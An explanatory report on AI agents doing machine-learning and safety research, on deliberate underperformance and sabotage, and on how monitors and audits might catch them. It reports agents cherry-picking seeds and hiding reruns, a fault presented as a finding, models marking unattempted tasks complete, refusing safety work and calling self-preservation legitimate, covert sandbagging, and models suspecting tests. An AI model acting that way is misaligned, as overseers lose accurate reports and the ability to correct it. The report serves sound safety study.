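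Shared documents may be a bigger problem, since Gordian had access to the NRC's document database and SimplifAI also answers from NRC documents. Suppose a new reactor has a coolant that burns in air, but most of the earlier applications in the database are for water-cooled reactors. The applicant's AI follows those examples and leaves out the fire hazard. An NRC reviewer then asks a chatbot which topics similar applications covered, and the answer includes nothing that the new application lacks. Neither side has considered the fire, even though both tools used their sources accurately.

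The same company could also end up supplying AI to both applicants and reviewers. Atomic Canyon already sells AI to plants, and its agreement with Oak Ridge concerns AI for reviewing applications. A fault in how its software reads technical documents could then affect both the application and the review.

Direct communication between AI agents would go further. *Overcoming the Regulatory Bottleneck via Agent-to-Agent Protocols* (2026) presents nuclear licensing as a case study. Dave's version has two routes, a quick exchange between the agents and a formal request for information. The quick route suits a missing page or a broken reference. But when a question about a safety limit is asked formally, the applicant's engineers have to think about the answer, and others can examine the record. If the agents settle such a question between themselves, the engineers on both sides may never learn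 that the design had a weak point. It therefore matters who decides which questions are minor enough for the quick route.

Under a rule the NRC finalised in October 2026, applicants may use test data from other government agencies' demonstration reactors, but they must identify any differences in design, site or hazards that could affect safety. *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026) reports that the agency will still evaluate each commercial project independently. The NRC could likewise ask applicants who use AI drafts to identify where their design differs from the earlier applications that the AI used.

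Applicants could also name the model they used, as designers of some road structures are already asked to do in British guidance, so that NRC staff could choose a different one. A different model wouldn't help with shared documents. For those, a reviewer could list the hazards of the new design before opening the applicant's draft or asking the chatbot, and repeat the most important calculations with separate software. Both steps take time, and an 18-month deadline leaves less of it.

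## Machine-learning research carried out by AI agents

An engineer can check a reactor calculation by repeating it with separate software, because engineers largely agree on how such calculations should be done. Research is harder to check, because it aims to find something nobody knows yet. In machine learning, the field that builds and trains AI models, AI agents now attempt whole research projects. They come up with an idea, write the code, run the experiments and write the paper.

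Three evaluations from 2026 show how machine-learning research projects carried out by AI agents go wrong. The evaluators had an advantage over ordinary reviewers because somebody already knew what a good result looked like.

### A method the models had never seen

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen (2026) of Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, tested whether agents could match a recent human discovery without having read about it. Two models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, had to invent a method for improving a language model after its initial training, and the method had to beat a strong existing one. Each model had 3,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one hour's use of one AI chip) and no internet access.

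The human discovery was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), from *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026). A model that practises on coding problems usually learns only whether each attempt succeeded, so if a 200-line program fails, it gets no information about which line was wrong. SDPO also uses feedback such as the error message. The model processes its failed attempt again with the message included and recalculates how likely each word should be. Training then moves the model towards making those predictions without the message.

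Epoch expressed the agents' results as a share of SDPO's gain:

share = (agent's score − baseline score) / (SDPO's score − baseline score).

For example, if the baseline scored 50 and SDPO scored 60, a share of 15 percent would mean a score of 51.5. Owen and Bye (2026), in a summary with the same title, report that Sol's method achieved a share of 35 percent on a generous assessment but made training much slower. At similar training times, and excluding gains from outside the scope of the task, the share was 15 percent. Owen's figure for Fable 5 is 2 percent, which Owen and Bye describe as no improvement.

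Comparison with the known answer showed how little the agents had found. Sol's write-up described a method in detail and reported a modest gain, but someone who read only the write-up could not have known that a gain nearly seven times as large was possible. The models' transcripts suggest that Sol copied earlier methods it had access to. Both write-ups barely acknowledged existing work, even where the models' reasoning showed that they had drawn on it. Owen and Bye found the write-ups misleading, though not directly untrue.

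This kind of test soon becomes outdated because newer models may have been trained on the paper. Epoch also tried two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO. It never mentioned SDPO, although it had searched the code for the name. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several failed experiments. Neither model matched the original paper's score, so knowing the idea was not enough to reproduce the result.

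The comparison is somewhat unfair to the agents. SDPO is a human success that Epoch picked after the fact, and most human ideas for training methods presumably fail too. A typical researcher with 3,000 GPU-hours might not have found anything as good. But such a failure would do little harm if the write-up made it clear, and the agents' write-ups obscured their failures.

### The best of ten runs

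Training a model involves chance, such as in the order of the training examples. A number called the random seed determines these chance events, so the same code gives a slightly different score with each seed.

Suppose the standard method averages 60.0 points on a test, and an agent invents a method that is no better. The new method's scores also average 60.0, with a standard deviation of 0.8. The agent runs it with ten seeds and gets

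58.7, 59.1, 59.4, 59.7, 59.9, 60.2, 60.3, 60.6, 60.9 and 61.2.

The agent reports that the new method scored 61.2 and the standard method 60.0. It did get both scores, and it may sincerely believe that the best run shows what the method can do. But the 1.2-point gain comes entirely from choosing that run.

A gain of this size is what one should expect. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the best of n runs lies on average

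E = ∫ z · n · φ(z) · Φ(z)ⁿ⁻¹ dz

standard deviations above the mean. Here φ(z) is the density of the normal distribution at z, and Φ(z) is the chance that a single run falls below z. The expression multiplies the density for one run at z by the chance that the other n − 1 runs are all lower, and by n because any of the runs could be the best. For ten runs, E is 1.54, and 1.54 × 0.8 is about 1.2 points.

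| Runs of a useless method | Best run, in standard deviations above the mean | Expected spurious gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 points |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.5 points |
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.9 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | **1.2 points** |
| 100 | 2.51 | 2.0 points |

A reviewer has to use new seeds, because repeating the best run with the same seed could well give 61.2 again and would not expose the problem. The average of ten new runs would have a standard error of 0.8/√10, or 0.25 points, so it would rarely be more than half a point from 60.0 and the supposed gain would disappear.

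Small real gains take more runs to confirm. A reviewer needs about 20 runs of each method for a true difference of 0.5 points to equal two standard errors, and few reviewers have the compute for that if a run takes hundreds of GPU-hours. It is much easier for the author to report every run and its seed from the start.

In the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's autoresearch project, agents already adjust a training program to improve its score. According to *An Apple Picking Model for AI R and D*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the changes that worked included new random seeds. Changing the seed raised the score, but there is no reason to expect it to help anyone who trains a different model.

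When Epoch's two models struggled to make progress, they repeated almost identical training runs, and their transcripts show that both recognised this would falsely inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model being trained). Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing and for some of the measures. Sol's didn't mention them at all, so even a very careful reader would have had no reason to suspect them. Owen and Bye leave open how far this was intentional cheating, confusion or incoherent behaviour, but the transcripts were enough to discount the gains whatever the cause.

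### Experts who had already done the work

Rerunning an experiment with new random seeds can show that a result was luck, but not that the agent ran the wrong experiment. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) looked for that kind of failure by giving agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The papers' original authors graded the results.

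The agents completed all the engineering without human help, so a reviewer who checked only whether the code ran would have found few problems. But the agents made no substantial progress on either research question, and the original authors rejected both results.

Kirgis and colleagues call this a shadow evaluation. They chose it partly because they consider blind peer review overstretched, erratic and often poor. That view is consistent with how few planted errors medical referees find. A grader who has worked on a question knows which obvious approaches fail and what a convincing answer would need, but may undervalue a good answer that differs from their own. Two questions are too few to show how often agents fail, and the two papers may have been unusually hard.

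Epoch's staff tested AI models on tasks from their own jobs. In the October round, they gave six models 11 tasks, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the requirements that staff would apply to a colleague's work. It adds that if a person had submitted any of these pieces of work, it would have been rejected or sent back for revision.

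One of Astra's mistakes would have been easy to miss in a finished report. While running a pilot experiment on other AI models, it set too low a limit on how much text they could produce, and 22 percent of the runs returned no answer. Astra then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do.

Suppose 78 of 100 runs finish and 70 of those give the right answer. The model's score is 70 percent if the 22 empty runs count as wrong, but about 90 percent if they are excluded. Repeating the experiment with new seeds and the same limit would keep producing the wrong finding. To catch the error, someone has to look at the empty answers, suspect the setup and run the experiment again with a higher limit.

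*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes the next round, published in November. Staff again graded the work by hand. None of the six models met the standard for an employee on any task, but two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings.

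The models also preferred their own output to better human work, which is a good reason for people to do the grading. This preference could also help explain why the models settled for their first attempts. Better models may not solve the problem. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports on a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, in which greater capability did not reduce models' bias towards their own work and could make it worse. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) concludes that the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, an AI system that reviews papers, can't be trusted on its own. Reviews that also examined the files behind each paper found further failures.

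All these results may soon be out of date. Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task from its test because Fable 5.1 usually gets it right on the first try, and Epoch's staff now partly automate that step. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. If agents begin to answer questions that no expert has worked on, nobody will be able to grade their answers the way the NeurIPS authors did.

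### Why some research is easier to check

Research is easiest to check when it produces a score that anyone can measure again. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, gave people eight hours of working time to make a training script run faster with the help of either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Anyone can check a script's speed by running and timing it. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that the others reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

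A script can finish early by training the model less, so a reviewer who times the script should also test the model it produces. With both measurements, the reviewer hardly needs to know how the agent found the improvement.

| Claim | Quick check | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|
| This script trains a model twice as fast | Time it | The model may be worse |
| This method raises test scores by one point | Run it with new seeds | The gain may disappear in larger models |
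| This method will keep future AI systems honest | None | Not applicable |

The last claim in the table is conceptual. One might argue for it that if developers train a model to be honest on questions whose answers they can check, the model learns a general habit of honesty, so it will also be honest on questions they can't check. Nobody can test that conclusion directly, because people don't know the answers to those questions.

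Researchers can test something similar by choosing hard questions whose answers they know, keeping those answers out of the training, and seeing whether the model is honest about them afterwards. A good result would support the argument. But a more capable model might be able to tell which questions people can check, and behave differently on the rest. Today's experiment can't rule that out, so the reviewer must still judge an argument about whether future models will resemble present ones.

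Most tests of AI research cover work that is easy to check. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, a post about the two NeurIPS questions, notes that agents' recent progress on such work has led to speculation that AI is about to automate its own development. Developers can also train agents directly on these tasks, because a computer can score the results. If agents improve faster at this work than at conceptual work, AI could help build more powerful models well before it helps much in deciding whether they are safe.

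### Automating alignment research

That possibility matters most for alignment research, which looks for ways to make AI systems act as people intend. Some researchers hope AI will do much of this work before anyone builds a system too capable for people to control. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith analysed this hope in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025). His goal is an AI that can do alignment research as well as the best human experts and is safe to use for it.

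Carlsmith distinguishes between empirical and conceptual alignment research. Empirical researchers run experiments on existing models, such as testing whether a monitor detects when a model lies. Conceptual researchers try to work out what dangers future systems could pose and whether a safety plan would deal with them. He expects empirical work to be easier to evaluate because it resembles other experimental sciences, whose results people have long experience judging. Conceptual arguments rarely come with a decisive experiment or a formal proof, and human experts in alignment disagree about many of them.

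He considers two ways to evaluate an AI's research. People can examine the output, perhaps with other AI systems helping them find gaps in an argument. They can also examine the process that produced it, for instance by testing whether the same system reasons reliably on questions with known answers. Epoch's transcripts are a simple example of how much the process can reveal, since they clearly showed the reruns that Sol's write-up omitted.

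Carlsmith mainly suggests automating the empirical work first, then using it to develop better ways of evaluating conceptual work. For example, agents might run hundreds of experiments on whether a debate between two AI systems helps people recognise a bad argument. He treats an AI that deliberately sabotages its research as a further problem. He also thinks the effort could fail simply because developers don't give it enough time or resources.

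The difficult step in this plan is the move from empirical to conceptual work. Researchers can score an experiment on debate only if they already know which arguments are good and which are bad. To rely on debate for a new argument about future AI, they would have to assume that the method works equally well there, and that assumption is itself conceptual. Experiments on many different subjects can make the assumption more plausible, but they can't test it on the cases people care about most.

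Researchers were already arguing about whether people could check such work. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent pessimist about AI, claimed in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that no output of an advanced AI would be both powerful enough to prevent a catastrophe and simple enough for people to check before using it. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, answered in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) that checking is usually much easier than inventing, in research and in other fields. If Christiano is right, people could make good use of AI ideas that they would never have had themselves.

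John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, argued in *The Case Against AI Control Research* (2025), a few months before Carlsmith's essay, that a different failure is more likely. He thinks AI will produce plausible research that doesn't solve the hard problems, and developers will rely on it because they can't tell the difference. This could happen without any AI intending harm. Carlsmith also takes this kind of failure seriously, but he is more hopeful that better evaluation can prevent it.

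The evaluations partly support Wentworth's worry. Epoch's agents wrote confident accounts of methods that did little, and GPT-6 Astra reported a fault in its own experiment as a finding. People did catch these failures, which favours Christiano, but they had help that may not be available in conceptual research. Epoch could compare the agents' methods with SDPO, and the NeurIPS authors had already done the research they were grading, so checking did not spare them that work.

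Carlsmith's plan therefore seems most promising for conceptual claims that also lead to predictions about models people can test soon. For example, if a certain kind of training makes models hide their mistakes, some effect should appear in the next generation of models. If a claim concerns only systems far beyond today's, agents could supply many more arguments without giving reviewers a better way to choose among them.

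## Deliberate underperformance and sabotage in AI safety research

An AI system that does safety research well may help people restrict, retrain or replace it. A system with aims of its own therefore has a reason to do the work badly. Epoch's agents misled readers about their results, but nothing suggests that they were trying to make the research fail.

Anthropic assesses this danger in a series of public reports. Its *Risk Report* (February 2026) describes eight pathways by which a model's actions could make a later catastrophe more likely. Two concern research output: broad sandbagging on safety work, which Anthropic calls "diffuse", and targeted sabotage of a few important results.

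### Slow damage and sudden damage

In broad sandbagging, a model would repeatedly do worse on safety tasks than it could. Each failure would look like ordinary incompetence and do little harm. Together, these failures could make safety research slow and unreliable while work on more powerful models continued at full speed.

Anthropic estimated in February that selective sandbagging was unlikely to more than quadruple the time needed for a particular experiment or safeguard. The estimate assumes that people take part in every critical piece of the research, which Anthropic expected to change as it developed agents to automate safety research.

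Targeted sabotage could do damage with a single false result. Suppose a company tests a monitor meant to detect when a model lies. The monitor catches 40 percent of lies, but the sabotaged experiment shows a rate of 95 percent. The company may then rely on the monitor for years and drop other safeguards that seem unnecessary as a result.

This would be harder than broad sandbagging. Anthropic says its researchers avoid relying on any one experiment and investigate a finding in more ways as they come to depend on it. A saboteur would have to find a very important result that nobody is likely to check.

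Anthropic rates how much each safeguard contributes to its confidence.

| Safeguard | Against broad sandbagging | Against targeted sabotage |
|---|---|---|
| The model seems to have no inclination to do it | **Strong** | Moderate |
| Monitoring | Weak | Moderate |
| People still take part in the research | Weak | Not rated |
| Training rewards good work on similar tasks | Weak | Not rated |

The evidence about whether the model is inclined to underperform deliberately or sabotage research comes mainly from an alignment assessment. Anthropic and outside testers put the model in simulated situations, watched how people used it and examined some of its internal workings. Anthropic reasons that a model that underperformed deliberately often enough to matter would need a persistent motive, which the assessment would probably have revealed. It is less sure about targeted sabotage, because a model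 might behave badly only in rare situations that the tests didn't include.

Monitoring depends heavily on the reasoning that models write out before they act. Anthropic thinks a model that sandbagged regularly would eventually mention it there. But when the motive and the means are both obvious, the model may not need to write anything down, which would leave the monitor with nothing to find. Anthropic therefore considers monitoring a weak safeguard against broad sandbagging.

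To catch targeted sabotage, the company relies on employees who watch the model work, automated checks of past coding sessions, and checks of pull requests. It argues that catching even a small share of attempts would be enough, because one clear case would prompt a search for the others and people could still reverse most of the harm.

How well this argument works depends on the number of attempts. If monitoring catches each attempt with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of catching at least one of n attempts is

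1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If monitoring has a 10 percent chance of catching each sabotage attempt, it has an 88 percent chance of catching at least one of 20 attempts, but only a 27 percent chance of catching at least one of three. Targeted sabotage might take only three attempts. Anthropic also expects monitoring to work less well when a model suggests hypotheses or interprets results than when it writes code.

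Anthropic relies almost entirely on its belief that the model isn't inclined to sandbag broadly, because it rates every other safeguard against this as weak. The company isn't confident that it could detect sandbagging just by noticing poor performance in some areas of research, because the areas differ too much in difficulty.

### METR's doubts about "very low"

Anthropic first tried this kind of assessment on Claude Opus 4. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded that the risk of sabotage contributing to a catastrophe was very low but not completely negligible. They were moderately confident that the model had no consistent dangerous goals and couldn't reliably carry out complex sabotage undetected. METR (2025) reviewed the pilot and agreed that the risk was low.

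In February 2026, Anthropic gave the more capable Claude Opus 4.6 the same "very low but not negligible" rating. Its *Sabotage Risk Report* gives the reasons for the rating and covers the same pathways as the broader February report. Anthropic again asked METR for a review.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) accepts the report's rating but finds some of the reasoning weak. The table compares the report and the review on the main points.

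| Anthropic's reasoning | METR's objection |
|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 is similar to Opus 4.5, which showed no warning signs | The changes in scale and training may be too large for the older model to offer much reassurance |
| Tests found no consistent dangerous goals, and the model very probably couldn't have hidden them | The model may recognise that the tests are artificial |
| None of 16 employees surveyed thought it could replace an entry-level researcher within three months | Five had at first called this likely or already possible, and changed their answers after Anthropic followed up |
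| The model has little ability to reason without writing its reasoning down | Anthropic didn't try hard enough to bring out that ability before measuring it |

METR fully agreed that targeted sabotage added little risk, but only mostly agreed about broad sandbagging. It didn't think the alignment assessment was sensitive enough to give strong assurance about the model's inclinations, the only safeguard against broad sandbagging that Anthropic had rated as strong.

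METR had also found cheating when it measured the models' abilities on software tasks, in 19 runs by Opus 4.6 and five by Opus 4.5, although it hadn't checked both models in the same way. Opus 4.6 also often seemed to rationalize accepting an incomplete solution, for example by calling it "directionally correct". This behavior made METR suspect that the assessment had missed other problems, although the behavior doesn't amount to a secret plan to undermine research.

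METR added that it would have been less confident in the rating if Opus 4.6 hadn't already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. That record is useful evidence about conspicuous harm but much weaker evidence about broad sandbagging, because few members of the public ask a model to do safety research, and a failure in that work would rarely count as an incident.

The review was only partly independent. METR saw the unredacted report and got answers to more than two dozen questions, but Anthropic had the right to veto publication. METR wants to limit that right in future to removing sensitive information. But METR has published harsher verdicts on Anthropic. Its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) finds that the February report doesn't adequately support its conclusion about a different danger, AI that speeds up research too quickly.

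### Why the rating rose in August

Anthropic published its next overall report on August 14, covering events up to July 15, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The company raised its rating of the risk from misalignment, meaning AI that acts against its developers' intentions, from "very low" to "low".

*Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), a commentary by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, examines the new report. Anthropic attributed the change to recent cybersecurity incidents and greater uncertainty, and thought its arguments probably still supported calling the risk "very low". Mowshowitz disagreed and was inclined to call it "medium". Neither defines these terms precisely, so readers cannot convert the change into a probability.

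In one evaluation, Anthropic's models had unintended internet access 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic found out only when events at OpenAI led it to review its old records. The incidents weaken the claim that Anthropic would notice sabotage of safety research, though they didn't involve any.

The August report also covers more capable models, including Model 2, which Anthropic uses only internally. On a set of difficult problems that Anthropic's researchers had already solved, Model 2 found the cause 62.8 percent of the time. Anthropic thinks a model that scored 85 percent could fully substitute for its research staff. As models approach that level, people will probably take part in less of the research, which would further weaken one of the already weak safeguards against broad sandbagging.

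In August, Anthropic claimed that its models can't do much in secret, and acknowledged that many of its other claims would fail if this one were wrong. Mowshowitz thinks the claim is probably true for now, but points out that the evidence comes from evaluations, and a model good at hiding its abilities might recognise an evaluation and hide them there too.

### The UK institute's tests

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, looked for sabotage directly. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, April 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and an early version of Claude Opus 4.5.

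Each model played a research assistant inside an AI company and had to help change, improve or monitor an AI model. The researchers varied four things:

- the purpose of the research, such as reducing a model's efforts to preserve itself or improving its mathematics
- the task, such as writing training data or summarising experiments
- whether the research concerned the assistant itself or another model
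- whether the assistant worked alone or with a user

A second AI played the user and supplied the results of the assistant's commands. If the assistant refused or suspected a test, the second AI could go back to an earlier point and try again. The researchers copied the tools and format of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to make the simulation realistic.

The researchers found no confirmed sabotage. An AI grader flagged a few conversations, but the ones that people then reviewed were all false alarms, mostly because the model had a reasonable justification for an imperfect choice. The grader may also have missed some sabotage, since the researchers had no real case to tune it on.

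Sonnet 4.5 and the early version of Opus 4.5 often refused to help, especially with safety research. They sometimes argued that a model's efforts to preserve itself were legitimate, or that an AI shouldn't take part in its own training without human approval. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 refused much less often. Surprisingly, whether the research concerned the assistant itself or another model made no overall difference to the refusals.

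A refusal is much less dangerous than sandbagging because the researcher knows about the refusal and can give the work to someone else. But Sonnet 4.5 and the early Opus 4.5 often submitted tasks as complete without attempting them when they worked alone. A company that counted submissions without reading them would record those tasks as done.

The models also refused work outside the tests. Sonnet 4.5 refused to format some text for the study itself on the grounds that the research involved deception. It also objected to a project that would have made models less likely to notice a test, but agreed to help after a researcher explained in writing why the work mattered. The early Opus 4.5 refused even with the explanation.

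The models may have behaved well because they suspected a test. When they could reason before answering, the early Opus 4.5 mentioned this possibility unprompted in 17.1 percent of cases and Sonnet 4.5 in 36.3 percent. On ordinary coding tasks, none of the models could reliably tell the simulation from real use. They recognised the sabotage scenarios more easily because the stakes were high, which is hard to avoid in any test of high-stakes research. The researchers couldn't see GPT-5's full reasoning, so they know less about whether it suspected a test.

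Tests like these could miss rare sabotage even if the models behaved as they would at work. A model that sabotaged a random 1 percent of its projects would have a 37 percent chance of sabotaging none of 100 test projects. A model that sabotaged projects only when it was confident of not getting caught might never do so in a test.

Souly and colleagues describe their results as initial evidence against a tendency to sabotage safety research. That seems right for the four models they tested, but those models are now old. In simulations from summer 2026, Anthropic (2026) found that some newer models covertly changed code or mislabelled transcripts, although its researchers were looking for situations that would bring out such behaviour.

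### GPT-6 Astra and safety tasks

The strongest evidence of covert underperformance by a widely used model concerns OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. When the model came out, OpenAI admitted in its system card, a report on the model's abilities and risks, that if Astra tried to sandbag (deliberately underperform) covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it". The AI publication Transformer quotes Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, as "very worried" that Astra was sandbagging on safety tasks it didn't like.

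*Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026) summarises a later investigation by OpenAI, which documented cases in its own safety research where a model withheld help without disclosing it. The investigation also found that Astra completed fewer coding tasks when they were framed as safety research than it did on matched tasks without that framing. Much of the gap remained after OpenAI excluded open refusals and cases in which the model said it intended to withhold help.

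The matched tasks largely rule out the explanation that safety research is simply harder. They show that Astra could do better, but not why it did worse. It may have held back because of what the research would lead to, which would be sandbagging. Or training may have made it wary of requests that mention deception or dangerous behaviour, which are common in safety research, so that it made less effort without regard to the consequences.

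The most worrying part of the gap is the part that came without any stated intention to underperform. It fits Anthropic's warning in February that a model might sandbag without writing anything about it. It also suggests that training a model to write good code may not ensure that it writes good code for safety research, which is one reason to treat such training as a weak safeguard.

OpenAI nevertheless describes Astra as better aligned than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. Both findings can be true because safety research may be a small share of ordinary coding work, so a model could improve greatly on average and still do worse on the tasks that safety researchers care about most.

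Models also underperform for reasons unrelated to safety. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* argues that AI systems barely try on tasks that are very hard to check, such as conceptual writing. It attributes this mainly to training that rewards work for looking successful. Such a model has no hidden aim, but it could weaken conceptual safety research as much as a sandbagging model could. Correcting how its work is graded during training might help, but searching for bad motives would not.

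### Why a flagged project is probably honest

An audit could in principle catch sabotage that monitoring misses. In the same November 2026 study, human auditors scored 0.59 at telling sabotaged research projects from honest ones, where 0.5 is chance, and fully identified 17 percent of the planted flaws.

Even a better audit would have trouble if sabotage is rare. Suppose that 1 percent of projects are sabotaged and that an audit flags half of those, along with 30 percent of the honest ones. Out of 1,000 projects, ten are sabotaged and 990 are honest. The audit flags five of the ten and 297 of the 990, or 302 in total. The share of flagged projects that are sabotaged is

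5 / (5 + 297) = 1.7 percent.

A flagged project is therefore still more than 98 percent likely to be free of sabotage. The audit also clears 698 projects, five of which (0.7 percent) are sabotaged. Before the audit, each project had a 1 percent chance of being sabotaged, so neither result changes that chance much.

The next table shows what would have to change, assuming throughout that the audit flags half of the sabotaged projects.

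| Projects that are sabotaged | Honest projects that the audit flags | Flagged projects that are sabotaged |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 30% | **1.7%** |
| 1% | 5% | 9% |
| 1% | 0.5% | 50% |
| 50% | 30% | 62.5% |

When sabotage is rare, an audit can flag only about one honest project in 200 if half of its accusations are to be right. That would be very difficult because honest research is full of dead ends, odd choices and real mistakes. The last row shows why an audit can look much more useful in an experiment, where researchers often sabotage half of the projects.

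Even if a second auditor worked independently and had the same error rates as the first, only 2.7 percent of the projects that both flagged would be sabotaged. The share would probably be lower in practice, because both auditors would tend to suspect the same honest projects when those projects contained strange choices.

Anthropic's own monitoring has a similar problem. METR had urged the company to check nearly all of its coding sessions instead of about 10 percent, and by August an automated monitor was checking far more of them. Anthropic added a second automatic filter to limit the number of false alarms its staff had to review. According to Mowshowitz, the filter cut false alarms by a factor of about 185, but in two cases it also discarded most of the genuine alarms. People then read about 50 sessions a week. This is a reasonable compromise for catching behaviour that a model repeats,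 but it could easily miss the only evidence of a single act of targeted sabotage.

### Repairing flaws without proving intent

An audit can improve the research even when it can't justify an accusation of sabotage. A good auditor names a possible flaw rather than just calling the project suspicious, so someone can correct the flaw and see whether the conclusion changes. The result is the same whether the flaw was deliberate or accidental.

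If a corrected experiment shows that the monitor that seemed to catch 95 percent of lies catches only 40 percent, the company should stop relying on it that day. An investigation into whether the AI falsified the result on purpose could take months and might never reach an answer. Waiting for it would leave a poor safeguard in use and, if the AI did falsify the result on purpose, let the sabotage succeed.

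Repair is also worthwhile because it corrects honest mistakes. Suppose that 60 of the 297 honest projects flagged by the audit contain an error that changes the conclusion. A company that acted only on proven sabotage would repair at most five projects and leave those 60 wrong. A company that tested every suspected flaw could repair all 65 if its auditors had found the right flaws. Anthropic's February definition of sabotage included harm that a model causes inadvertently, whereas the August report excludes honest mistakes. The February definition is more useful to someone deciding whether to trust a research result.

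Repairs take time and computing power, and many suspicions will turn out to be wrong, so it makes sense to start with flaws that would change an important decision, such as whether to release a model. For the few results that matter most, researchers could repeat the study from the original question, using a different model and without looking at the first attempt. That could reveal a wrong conclusion even if auditors missed the flaw that caused it.

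Intent still matters when a company decides whether to keep using a model, or whether to recheck everything else the model has done. For broad sandbagging, the best evidence would come from many matched tasks like those OpenAI used. Suppose a model completes 70 percent of ordinary tasks and 60 percent of equally difficult ones that it believes are safety research. The standard error of the difference, with n tasks of each kind, is

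√(0.7 × 0.3/n + 0.6 × 0.4/n) = √(0.45/n).

A gap of 10 percentage points equals two standard errors when there are 180 tasks of each kind. A company that uses a model heavily could easily run that many, as long as somebody can grade them. Conceptual research tasks are much harder to grade.

The comparison would be almost useless against targeted sabotage, because one falsified experiment hardly changes an average. The company would have to look for connections between flaws, such as several that all make the same safeguard seem better than it is. It can do this only if researchers record each serious flaw when they correct it, along with the model responsible and the conclusion the flaw affected. Otherwise, a researcher who fixes a bug may erase the only evidence of a pattern. In its review of the 2025 pilot, METR had already recommended better tracking of incidents.
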